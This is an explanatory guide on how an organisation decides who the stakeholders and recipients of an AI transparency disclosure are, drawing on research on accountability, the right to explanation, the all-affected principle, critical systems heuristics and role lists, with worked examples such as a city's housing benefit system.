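# How to decide who the stakeholders of an AI transparency disclosure are and what each needs from it

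## What an AI transparency disclosure is and why its readers should be settled first

An AI transparency disclosure is information that an organisation gives to someone outside the team that runs an AI system, about the system or a decision it made or informed. The organisation may publish it, send it as a notice, supply it on request or share it in confidence. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require many of these disclosures, and most statements of AI principles recommend them. *State of the Evidence*, a survey of research on algorithmic transparency (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), cites a review of 84 ethics documents in which transparency was the most frequent principle.

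Disclosures vary a good deal:

- An entry in a public register. UK government departments publish records of their algorithmic tools on a standard template; the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* counted 125 of them in April 2026.
- A notice to a job applicant. An employer in New York City must notify candidates 10 business days before it uses an automated hiring tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.
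- A reply to a data access request. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Norval, Cornelius and colleagues (2022), in *Disclosure by Design*, explain, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them and for its reasons for using that data.
- A model's published safety report. The developer describes the model's intended uses, test results and known risks, often in a document called a model card or system card.
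- A file sent to a regulator. Data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need for their work, and the public may never see what they receive.

The organisation that makes a disclosure is the discloser. A stakeholder is a person or group with an interest in the system or in what the discloser reveals about it, whether or not they read the disclosure. A recipient is a stakeholder to whom the discloser addresses the disclosure. In the New York case, the employer is the discloser and the applicant is the recipient. The firm that sold the hiring tool is a stakeholder but not a recipient, because the employer did not address the notice to it.

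Some writers use "disclosure" more narrowly. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, mostly use it to mean labels that tell people they are dealing with an AI or with AI-generated content. These labels are one of many kinds of disclosure.

The recipient is fairly easy to identify in four of the five examples, but harder for the register entry. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* describes the records as open to the general public and interested stakeholders, which excludes nobody. Valderrama and colleagues, who looked at registers in several countries, thought it important to ask who could actually use the entries to judge a system.

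### The argument for starting with the reader

The argument for identifying a disclosure's readers before writing it took its present form in a few papers published in 2021 and 2022, mostly from the University of Cambridge and New York University. It rests on two premises, both of which need some defence.

A disclosure exists so that somebody can understand something and act on it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who described accountability as a relationship in which an actor gives an account to a forum (a court, a regulator, the public) that can discuss it and impose consequences. If the forum can do nothing with the account, the actor has not been accountable in any useful sense. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, restate the idea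 for public services. They call transparency meaningful when it is technically feasible, connects to people's lives, and supports the possibility of action.

Most of the pressure on a discloser comes from the prospect of a reader who will respond. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on public disclosure rules, which found that the effective rules first changed what consumers did, and companies changed as a result. A document that no one can use exerts little pressure of this kind. Publication may still improve the discloser's conduct even if nobody reads the result. Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on organisational research which holds that transparency projects change the organisations they expose. This seems plausible, because a department that has to write down what a tool is for may realise that it hasn't decided.

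The other premise is that people differ in how they use information and in what they can understand. Cobbe and colleagues note that a financial regulator needs different information than a manager checking compliance with internal policy, and that a person subject to a decision may need different information than a court that must assign liability for harm.

A recent survey complicates this premise by finding that different groups wanted much the same things from transparency. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. All three groups ranked protecting privacy among their top two goals for transparency, and all cared most about accuracy and privacy when using AI tools. Yet 53% of builders said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of end-users. Only 32%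 of end-users had heard of model cards, compared with 76% of builders. Priorities also changed with the task. The share of end-users who wanted to know the limits of the tool's proper use rose from 12% for a low-stakes question to 44% for a health question.

People in different roles may share broad goals but still differ in which documents they can use, and the same person will want different facts on different occasions. A reader is therefore better described by the decision they face, as in "a patient deciding whether to rely on this answer", than by a job title. The survey had no separate group for people about whom a system makes decisions, such as benefit claimants or job applicants, and their goals may differ more from those of the other groups.

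If both premises hold, a discloser needs to know who will read a disclosure, and why, to choose its content well. Even within a single topic, such as training data, different readers need different disclosures. Shen and colleagues matched people's aims for training data information with the least disclosure that would serve each aim. A consumer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a reliable statement of whether the dataset contains any. Someone who wants to know whether their own name and likeness went into a particular model needs a way to query the dataset and get a yes or no. An auditor who wants to judge whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample, or all of it. California's law on training data, AB 2013, requires high-level summaries, which help the consumer but do little for the other two. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch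 between a rule's aim and the disclosure it requires a "specification gap". A discloser can fully comply with an instruction to "describe the training data" without helping most readers.

### The usual order

Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) observe in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* that transparency researchers often start with a new technique for explaining algorithms and only later look for a need it could meet. They propose identifying the stakeholders first, then choosing a method based on the stakeholders' goals and purposes.

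Their main example is a system at Portugal's national employment agency that rates unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors use the rating when they assign people to retraining or other help. The developers gave counsellors a list of the factors that had pushed each person's score up or down, calculated with a widely used technique called SHAP. Agency officials received a bias audit of the whole algorithm. The unemployed people were not considered. Yet someone rated low risk who expects to struggle has a reason to appeal, since the rating affects what help they get.

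The counsellors' results were also mixed. Researchers found that the explanations raised confidence in the decisions but somewhat reduced their quality. One deployment cannot show that this is typical, but it does show that a discloser has to ask what recipients will do with the information, as well as who they are.

Bell and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that age counted most in the decision. The explanation may be correct, but the applicant can't change their age.

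The UK register is a milder case of the usual order, because its founders had readers in mind but the check on whether those readers benefit came late. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers, the first for a particular audience. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) lists, among the responsible team's aims for the coming year, finding out whether existing records achieve what the team originally set out to do. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the evaluation of how far the records raise public understanding and trust took place in March 2026. By then departments had written records for all the tools identified a year earlier.

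### Four tests of appropriate information

Cobbe and colleagues also offer a way to judge a disclosure. Information should be "contextually appropriate", by which they mean that it passes four tests. It should be:

- relevant to the accountability relationships involved, that is, to who is likely to owe an account, to whom and in what form;
- accurate, in the sense of correct, complete and representative;
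- proportionate to the transparency required, in its level of detail and in how much it tells about the workings of the process;
- comprehensible to the people who are likely to receive the account.

Accuracy is the only one of these that a checker could apply with just the document and the system, though even then, whether the document is "complete" depends on what it is for. Relevance, proportion and comprehensibility have no meaning until someone names a reader.

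A case from Norval and colleagues shows that the verdict depends on the reader. They obtained their own data from 20 popular online services, partly through GDPR access requests. Much of it arrived as technical files, with dates written as seconds since 1970 and entries such as "distance: 5008" that lacked a unit. That entry may well be accurate, but it fails the comprehensibility test for a runner who wants to check what an exercise app has stored. It would probably pass all four tests, or come close, for a programmer moving the same data into a rival app.

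The companies' files suit people who want to transfer their data to another service. But when Norval and colleagues asked 123 people in the UK to rank their reasons for requesting such data, only about 14% put this in their top three. About 64% included making sure that no unwanted data is stored.

### Publishing everything

Releasing everything and letting each reader take what they need doesn't settle who the readers are or what they need, because readers can miss things in the volume. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "strategic opacity" for cases where a discloser intentionally leaves people less informed by giving them too much information, or information in the wrong form, and "inadvertent opacity" for cases where this happens because the discloser has not considered the reader. Murray-Rust and colleagues add an older distinction, from the public administration scholar David Heald,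 between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where there are people able to process and use it. American home loans are an example of nominal transparency. Shen and colleagues note that borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not curb predatory lending.

Source code has the same weakness, even though it looks like the fullest disclosure. Valderrama and colleagues point out that only people with some expertise can work with it, that many models cannot run without their data, and that even experts cannot judge a system's effects from code without full documentation. Indiscriminate release of decision records also exposes facts about the people concerned.

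In a better version of the proposal, experts read the full release and explain it to everyone else. Shen and colleagues favour something like this because they think complete disclosures would overload average consumers. They want policy to support intermediaries, meaning recipients such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups who use information on behalf of others. This seems right, but it still involves deciding who the reader is. Intermediaries have their own needs, including a common format and a single place to find every company's filing, both of which Shen and colleagues recommend. Norval and colleagues also want raw data to remain available beside any readable version, because some recipients will want to analyse it. A bulk release can be right for a particular recipient, and a discloser can combine it with simpler versions in a layered disclosure.

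### Using a template

The other shortcut is to fill in a template and rely on its designers' judgment. Templates do make systems comparable and omissions visible. Shen and colleagues argue that compliance with AB 2013 is exceptionally hard to monitor because the law sets no standard format.

But whoever designs a template has already chosen a reader, often a technical one, and that choice may not fit the case at hand. Several recent papers report some version of this problem:

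- *PASTA* (2026) finds that existing templates emphasise technical capabilities over legal obligations, although most regulatory audits rely on documentation as their main evidence.
- *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most published system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the surrounding controls, such as logging and access rights. An organisation deciding whether to adopt the system needs to know about those.
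- *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) suggests that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools, when users need specific guidance on risks and limitations.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closest to a direct test, because it asked people in different jobs what a single card should contain. One developer wanted to know what data the system accesses about a given user, whether that data trains the model and how long the company stores it. A compliance expert wanted to know the system's risk level and how that level was decided. These are a few interview comments, and they prove little about developers or compliance experts in general. But both requests are reasonable, and a card could easily meet one and omit the other.

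Templates are still useful, and Smith and colleagues warn against using their survey to justify less documentation. A template works well once the discloser knows what it has to contain. They can then also see which fields nobody needs and which are missing.

### Where the analysis stops and design begins

Stakeholder analysis ends with a content specification, which lists the items a disclosure must contain and ties each one to a recipient, that recipient's purpose and a legal basis or limit. Wording, layout, order and interface are design decisions. Norval and colleagues make much the same distinction in their six-step document method, in which a range of design techniques can shape a disclosure's appearance once its substance is settled.

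Design matters no less than content. The same researchers showed their 123 participants two versions of one disclosure from an invented exercise app. Both contained the same information, but one imitated the usual technical files, while the other grouped related facts and put routes on a map. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 25 for the files and 87.5 for the redesign, and 98% of participants preferred the redesign. The comparison somewhat favors the redesign, because the files were very easy to improve on and the researchers measured how confident people felt in their answers, not whether the answers were right. These limits alone can't explain such a large gap. But the redesign could not have helped participants answer a question if the files lacked the information.

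The analyst and the designer share the work of making a disclosure comprehensible. The analyst records what recipients can be expected to know and not know, such as that job applicants will not recognise the term "false positive rate". The designer writes a sentence that avoids the term and tests it on real applicants. The designer has to revise the disclosure if applicants overlook a fact that is on the page, and the analyst has to reopen the specification if they ask for a fact that nobody listed.

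## Who counts as a stakeholder, and which stakeholders should be recipients

A content specification matches each item to a recipient, and the discloser picks the recipients from a longer list of stakeholders. Writers on business, law, political theory and software design have proposed different criteria for who belongs on that list, and they give different answers for some people. Suppose a city uses an AI system to help decide who gets housing benefit. A refused claimant is a stakeholder under every criterion, but the claimant's partner, a local journalist and a taxpayer who will never claim are stakeholders under only some.

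### Four criteria

The widest criterion comes from management. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984) defined a stakeholder in an organisation as any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of the organisation's objectives. Stakeholder Forum, a sustainability organisation, quotes a similar definition that a business council later adopted. The council wanted companies to look beyond customers, shareholders, managers and staff to suppliers, local communities and pressure groups.

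Freeman was advising managers, who need to know about anyone able to help or obstruct them, so his definition includes people with no moral claim on the organisation. The journalist counts because a critical story could end the city's project, and someone planning a false claim counts because fraud costs the city money. Robert Phillips, another management scholar, later separated the stakeholders to whom an organisation has a moral obligation from those who matter only because of what they can do to the organisation or to the first group. Without such a distinction, Freeman's definition excludes hardly anyone, which makes it useful for drawing up a first list of stakeholders but a poor guide to which of them to write for.

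A cautious legal department might start from the other end and count only people whom the law entitles to something. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, is a good example because its conditions are so specific. A person can demand an explanation from the deployer if:

- the deployer made a decision about that person on the basis of an AI system's output;
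- the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, leaving aside critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects, or affects the person to a similarly significant degree;
- the person considers the impact harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The refused claimant probably qualifies, but the journalist, the taxpayer and people harmed by a system outside the high-risk list do not. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also points out the restriction to listed high-risk systems.

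A court can apply this criterion, but entitlements change when people's interests have not. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) objected that the rules proposed at the time required transparency towards the users of AI systems, but gave affected people only notice that an algorithm had played a part. Article 86 entered the Act later, with little discussion, according to AlgoSoc. A refused claimant had the same reason to want an explanation before and after that change. Entitlements also vary with who runs the system. Bell and colleagues note that a French law of 2016 gives people affected by AI in the public sector a right to an explanation, but this doesn't help someone turned down by a private lender. Anyone with a legal entitlement has to be a recipient, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a person should not be.

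Under an accountability criterion, a stakeholder is anyone with the standing to demand an account from the discloser and to judge it, which Mark Bovens calls the "forum". Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022) offers the fullest argument about who has that standing. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He argues that power is legitimate only if it keeps to known limits and the community has authorised it, so the people who authorise it must be able to find out whether the powerful are keeping to those limits. In his hypothetical example, a state uses its power well but fails this test because its citizens could never discover whether it does.

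Lazar concludes that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, and also to the individuals they make decisions about. This makes even taxpayers who will never claim benefits central stakeholders. Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows why this is reasonable. An automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had received benefits, and a class action later revealed that it had averaged their incomes without the authority to do so. Each person could dispute their own debt, but the use of an improper rule concerned the whole political community.

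Applied strictly, the accountability criterion excludes people who are affected by a decision but cannot demand an account of it, such as children or visa applicants abroad. Lazar avoids this only by adding a separate duty owed to people whose freedom the system restricts.

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, sets out a method for taking human values into account when building technology. It defines direct stakeholders as individuals or organisations who interact directly with a computer system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as all other parties affected by its use. For example, designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but paid too little attention to patients, who never used the system. A later definition in UW Pressbooks' *Glossary* covers everyone who "might reasonably be affected",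 which includes foreseeable effects as well as actual ones.

In the housing case, the caseworker who reads the score is a direct stakeholder, and the claimant's partner is an indirect one. One person can be both, such as a caseworker who is also a claimant. The criterion leaves out people who can influence the system but are not affected by it, such as the journalist.

No single criterion is enough for a disclosure. Friedman and colleagues' two categories are the best starting point because using them requires the analyst to look for people who never interact with the system. The analyst must then add the bodies that can hold the discloser accountable and everyone with a legal entitlement to information. The "can affect" half of Freeman's definition also helps identify people who might misuse the information.

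### Does a discloser owe information to everyone the system affects?

Official statements of principle often imply that everyone affected by an AI system should be a recipient. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) quotes one set of principles under which decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, "to those directly and indirectly affected". It also quotes an OECD recommendation that anyone affected should be able to understand the outcome and anyone adversely affected should be able to challenge it.

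These documents assert the duty without arguing for it. The nearest thing to a full argument is by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*. Adapted to disclosure, it runs as follows:

1. An AI system changes the lives of people who cannot reasonably avoid it.
2. Those people have a weighty interest in being able to speak up for themselves.
3. They cannot do so without information about the system, and no other measure would protect that interest as well.
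4. Providing the information imposes costs that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.
5. So the discloser owes them the information.

Vredenburgh calls the interest in premise 2 informed self-advocacy, which consists of the abilities to have a say in the rules, to plan one's conduct around them, and to get mistakes corrected. Teachers in Washington, D.C. lost all three when the city adopted a model called IMPACT to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could not find anyone to explain their scores, so they could not contest them or tell colleagues what to do differently.

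Premise 1 covers fewer people than "everyone affected". Vredenburgh applies the right only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot opt out of, either because the institutions are coercive or because they distribute essential goods. Welfare agencies and most employers fit this description, but a film recommendation service doesn't.

The argument also needs to explain why being affected gives someone a claim at all. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that similar arguments about democracy do not adequately specify what is wrong with being affected. A landlord who loses rent when a tenant's housing benefit stops is affected, but the city has made no decision about the landlord and set no rule for the landlord to follow. Premise 2 gives a strong claim to people who must live under the rules and a much weaker one to people who feel the consequences indirectly.

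Premise 3 is the most disputed. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, they object that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted (*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*). They have a point about error correction. Claimants might do better if a second official automatically reviewed every refusal than if they had to act on an explanation themselves. But a review would not help a claimant prepare next year's application, nor would it help a resident who thinks the rule itself is unfair.

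An accurate explanation that the person cannot understand would not serve the interest either, so premise 3 supports a duty to give information the person can use.

Premise 4 depends on what the discloser would have to reveal, so it can't be settled for all disclosures at once. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* warns that people will have no right in practice if they must show, at every request, that the answer would not conflict with a trade secret.

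With these corrections, the argument shows that a discloser owes usable information to people who are subject to a system's decisions and cannot avoid them. This group is large, but much smaller than the set of everyone affected.

### The objection that almost everyone is affected

Political philosophers have met the same difficulty when asking who should have a vote. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) states that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he noticed that it could extend the vote beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

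Robert Goodin also found a logical problem, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are, so nobody can draw up the electorate first. The only solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Because the voters also choose what to vote on, the principle must cover every possible outcome of every possible agenda. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin accepts that in an ideal world everyone would therefore have a vote on everything, everywhere. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading and concludes that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

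Disclosers face a similar problem. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs everyone could probably be called an indirect stakeholder, and that must be nearly true of a popular chatbot.

However, the circularity mostly disappears. A city that already runs its benefit system can look up whom it has refused, and that list doesn't depend on who reads the disclosure. The problem remains only when the disclosure comes before the decision. If the city publishes its plans so that residents can object, for example, it has to estimate who might be affected.

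The breadth of the principle causes more trouble for disclosure than for voting. Goodin argues that extra voters do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and make no difference to the result. Extra recipients do cause harm, because answering their questions makes the disclosure longer, and other readers can then miss the answers they need. This is the main reason to list many stakeholders but few recipients.

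Several writers have tried to narrow the principle according to how much a decision affects people. *The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) restricts it to organisations whose actions "regularly or deeply" affect a person's interests, and applies it to companies as well as governments. Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritising indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected, and large groups who are somewhat affected. These are sensible rules of thumb, but the analyst still has to judge what counts as "deeply" or "somewhat" affected.

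Fung and Gray describe a choice between giving an equal say to everyone affected above some threshold and giving each person a say in proportion to how much they are affected. Proportional voting is hard to organise, but giving people information in proportion to the effect on them is fairly easy, because a discloser can give a refused claimant the reasons for the refusal and give the neighbours a register entry.

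They also mention a modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire. If someone's important interests suffer and they have no influence, that is a reason to investigate. Likewise, a discloser should recheck the list when someone is heavily affected but receives nothing. Goodin's objection rules out using the principle to choose recipients, but it doesn't rule out this use, which needs no exact boundary.

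### Informing a representative instead

Goodin's work suggests a reply to the objection. The principle requires including all affected *interests*, and someone else can sometimes represent those interests. Parents vote partly with their children in mind, guardians act for people who can't act for themselves, and courts accept briefs on behalf of the environment. By the same reasoning, a discloser could inform one competent representative instead of ten thousand affected people. Vredenburgh's proposal is similar in that it relies on free experts to provide the explanations. Lazar also thinks it is unreasonable to tailor an explanation to every citizen, and requires only that any reasonably competent citizen be able to judge the system.

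According to Goodin, a good guardian must know what is in the other person's interests and be willing to act on it even when the guardian's own interests conflict. A tenants' advice charity would probably meet both conditions for housing claimants. A city-appointed ethics board might understand claimants well enough, but may well be unwilling to embarrass the city.

A good representative can receive most information about the system as a whole on claimants' behalf, but claimants themselves need to be told that a system was involved and why their own case was decided as it was. One expert reader can find out for everyone whether the system applies a lawful rule and treats similar claimants alike, because the answers are the same for all of them. But each claimant has to decide whether to appeal, and needs the reasons for their own refusal before the deadline passes. Claimants also have to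 know that the city used an AI system, or they will have no reason to ask the charity about it. Deciding how far to favour intermediaries when a discloser cannot serve everyone is a question of priority, and so is any ranking of stakeholders by their power, legitimacy and urgency.

### Ulrich's boundary questions

The discloser still has to decide where to stop adding stakeholders. Werner Ulrich's *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* calls this a boundary judgment, a choice about which facts, values and people to treat as relevant. Everyone who describes a problem makes such judgments, usually without noticing. Critical systems heuristics is a set of twelve questions for making them explicit.

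| Source of | Who? | What is their concern? | What makes it difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the system serve? | What is its purpose? | How do we measure improvement? |
| Power | Who can change the measure of improvement? | What resources do they control? | What conditions can they not control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What do people rely on as a guarantee of success? |
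| Legitimacy | Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | What frees them from the premises and promises of those involved? | Which view of improvement prevails, and how do people reconcile it with others? |

The legitimacy questions concern people who are affected but not involved, and the rest concern the people involved. The analyst asks each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. Where the two answers differ, the analyst has found a boundary that somebody should reconsider. Three of the questions show how this works for the city's benefit system.

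*Whose interests does the system serve?* In practice it may serve the finance department, because the city measures success by the overpayments it avoids. It should also serve people who are entitled to benefits. This difference suggests that the disclosure should include the number of eligible people the city refuses after a low score, which is probably missing now.

If the vendor chose the target that the model predicts, and only the vendor can change it, then the vendor belongs on the list of stakeholders. City officials may mistakenly believe that they can change this measure of improvement, so councillors need to know what the vendor controls. Lazar worries about this kind of arrangement. The head of the company that owns COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US courts use in decisions about pre-trial detention, could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt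 a different idea of fairness.

Ulrich's witness question is who speaks for those affected but not involved, including future generations and non-human nature. The claimant's children may have nobody to speak for them. If a tenants' charity or a child welfare body ought to do so, the analyst has found an intermediary that the discloser overlooked.

The questions do not produce correct answers, and Ulrich insists that no method could. Even choosing which stakeholders to consult is a boundary judgment. i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) repeats Ulrich's view that the final choice is a matter of legitimacy rather than validity, and that democratic institutions should make it. That suits a city with an elected council but helps a private company less, because the company could answer all twelve questions and only record its own preferences.

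The questions may be more powerful when outsiders ask them. Ulrich points out that nobody needs technical expertise to challenge a boundary. For example, a resident could challenge a plan for new farming methods in Guyana just by asking which local people have the means and skills to adopt them. A housing claimant could likewise ask whether faster online decisions help people without internet access. The city would have to answer or admit that it hadn't thought about them. To make such challenges possible, a discloser should keep a list of the people it considered and left out, with its reasons.

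### Hard cases

A stakeholder should normally become a recipient if they have a legitimate use for the information and the discloser can reach them without exposing somebody else. An intermediary meets this test by using the information on other people's behalf. An unintended reader is anyone who reads a disclosure that was not addressed to them, whether or not they are a stakeholder. Most disclosures on public websites will have unintended readers.

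People whose data trained a model, but who never use it, are easy to overlook as stakeholders. The closest case in Friedman and colleagues' work is a camera that showed a public plaza live on a large screen in a windowless office. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, but the researchers realised that people walking through the plaza, who did not know they were on screen, were stakeholders too. They surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about privacy, whether one person or millions would see the images. Men who had been in the plaza were also more concerned than men who had watched the screen, though the researchers found no such difference among women. This is one study of one kind of camera, but it suggests that a system's users can't be relied on to speak for the people in its data.

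People whose data is in a training set are therefore stakeholders. As recipients, they benefit from knowing where the data came from, whether their own data is included, and how to object. They have little use for the model's test scores, at least in this role. The developer usually can't write to each of them, so it has to publish this information and offer some way for people to check whether their data is included.

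The city could easily reach the other members of a benefits claimant's household. The claimant's partner, for example, loses income when the city refuses the claim, and is plainly an indirect stakeholder. However, Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to a person "subject to a decision", which most naturally means the claimant. The partner may have good reasons to want an explanation, but the full reasons for the refusal could reveal the claimant's health, debts or earnings, which would be dangerous in some households.

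It is better to give the reasons to the claimant, who can choose to share them, and to publish the general rules for everyone. If the system used the partner's income, the partner should also be told that and be able to correct the figure. The partner would then be a recipient for that one item and a member of the public for the rest. Young children can't use any of this information, so someone else has to act for them.

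Someone who would use the disclosure to cheat is a stakeholder under Freeman's definition. They may well be one under the other criteria too, since a dishonest claimant is still a claimant and a resident of the city. They should stay on the list because they still have a right to know why the city refused them. As a potential cheat, though, they are an unintended reader, so the discloser has to consider how they might use the disclosure without writing it to help them cheat.

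Cheating can be hard to separate from honest use because both involve adapting to information about the system. Vredenburgh counts planning around the rules as part of the interest that explanations protect. A claimant who learns that missing payslips often lead to refusal can send the payslips, as the city wants. But a claimant who learns that the system never compares declared income with tax records can lie about their income with little risk of being caught. What the city may have reason to withhold depends partly on whether the information describes the rules people must meet or gaps in how the city checks them.

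The last case is a person who is harmed by a disclosure but does not need to read it. For example, when a magazine labels an article as written with AI assistance, readers may think less of its author. *Who bears the cost of honesty?* (2026), a workshop at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, argues that revealing AI use can stigmatise the user, and that the stigma falls disproportionately on minoritised groups. Readers may mistake diligence for cheating, or a tool used as an accommodation for a sign of incompetence. The workshop refers to growing evidence but cites no studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible enough for disclosers to take seriously.

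The author is a stakeholder in the disclosure even if the AI system has done them no harm. They already know how they used the tool, so a list of information needs would leave them out. They need a say in what the magazine reveals. The magazine might be able to tell readers how its staff use AI in general without attaching a label to one person's work. Whether that is enough depends on what readers would do if they knew that this author used AI.

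## Ways of finding the stakeholders of a particular system

A criterion such as "everyone the system affects" does not name the stakeholders of a particular system, so an analyst also needs a way to find them. Filling in a ready-made list of roles may take an hour, while mapping workshops with outsiders can take weeks to arrange. Several other methods fall between these two in time and effort. Each method overlooks different people, so it is worth using at least two.

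### Role lists

The quickest method is to take a published list of roles and write down who fills each one. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) arrived at six roles by discussing many situations in which people use machine learning. They illustrate the roles with several cases, including a lender that uses a system to estimate whether applicants will repay.

| Role | Who fills it | In the loan case |
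|---|---|---|
| Creators | Those who own or build the system | The lender, or an outside developer |
| Operators | Those who give the system inputs and receive its outputs | Staff who deal with applicants |
| Executors | Those who make decisions informed by the system | Senior staff who set the lending rules |
| Decision subjects | Those whom the decisions affect | The applicant |
| Data subjects | Those whose personal data trained the system | Earlier applicants and other customers |
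| Examiners | Those who audit or investigate the system | The financial regulator or ombudsman |

Separating operators from executors shows who can change a decision. The employee at the counter tells the applicant the result, but more senior people decided what should happen at each level of risk. If a notice gives only the counter's phone number, a dissatisfied applicant will reach someone who can't change the result.

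One person can have several roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is the operator, the executor and the decision subject. Some roles are also open to dispute. When a doctor uses a system that recommends treatments, Tomsett and colleagues consider it debatable who the executor is, and they list both the patient and the medical staff. The doctor decides which options to offer and would have to answer for them to a medical authority, but the patient, or a parent or guardian, makes the final choice. If either person might be making the decision, both belong on the list, and the analyst doesn't need to settle which one it is.

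Applying the six roles to the city's housing benefit system would quickly identify the vendor, the caseworkers, the manager who sets the rules, the claimant and past claimants. The claimant's partner also fits the definition of a decision subject but is easier to miss, because the worked cases name only the applicant, the patient or the defendant, and a busy analyst will probably do the same. Under the definition of an examiner, a system has examiners only while someone is inspecting it, so the city should ask who *could* examine the system. Otherwise it will leave out the ombudsman until the first complaint arrives.

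New York University's Algorithmic Transparency Playbook, a course for organisations, has a shorter list. Data Responsibly's *Core Aspects of Transparency*, a page from the course, gives five groups:

- practitioners, who build and maintain the system;
- managers, who oversee it;
- humans in the loop, who use it in their work;
- compliance officers, who include auditors and policymakers;
- affected persons.

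The first three groups usually work for the discloser or its supplier, so the list works well for planning internal documents. Outsiders have to fit into the other two groups. "Compliance officers" covers both a company's own auditor and a member of parliament, and "affected persons" could mean the claimant, the partner or the landlord. People whose data trained the model have no group of their own.

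Any list of roles reflects the purpose its writers had in mind. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking AI systems against ethical principles, lists seven groups, including suppliers, regulators, "ethics validators" and two kinds of administrator. Someone refused benefits could only belong to the seventh group, visitors and the general public, which the method leaves out of its analysis of what stakeholders need from one another. Leaving this group out may be reasonable in an assurance case for specialists, but it would be a serious mistake in a disclosure about benefits.

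A language model can also list the stakeholders of a specific system. For *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, researchers gave a model an example about bank loans and asked for the stakeholders of a hiring system. The model divided them into active stakeholders, who shape the system, and passive ones, who feel its effects. Its list included other companies in the industry, which might copy the practice or face pressure to compete. To make their survey manageable, the researchers kept only four entries: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the hiring company. None of the four could investigate the system from outside. The list took almost no work to produce, and shortening it limited the result more than using a model did, so a discloser who shortens a list should keep the long version.

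Role lists work best as a first step in finding stakeholders, but they are a weaker guide to what each person needs to know, as *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues.

### Document Engineering

Some organisations find stakeholders as part of writing the document. Document Engineering, the six-step method that Norval and colleagues adapted for disclosures, begins this way. Organisations normally use it to turn forms that people read into structured files that computers can exchange. The adapted version goes in the opposite direction, from technical files to something a person can read:

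1. Analyse the contexts of use. Identify the potential stakeholders, what they might want from the disclosure, and what the law requires of it.
2. Analyse business processes, to find out what kinds of information the organisation holds and how it groups them.
3. Analyse the content and structure of existing disclosures.
4. Assemble components, by joining related pieces of information into units that make sense together.
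5. Assemble the components into a complete document.
6. Implement the document, and revise it as the system, its uses and the law change.

Step 1 needs a description of the system and the relevant law, and it produces requirements for everything that follows. For example, Norval and colleagues describe a hypothetical exercise app that tracks runs, streams music, and infers its users' shopping tastes and state of mind so that advertisers can target them. Suppose the analyst lists one stakeholder, a user in the EU who wants to check what data the company stores and why. Under the GDPR, the company's reply must give the data, the reasons for using it, and the recipients or types of recipient, all in clear and plain language.

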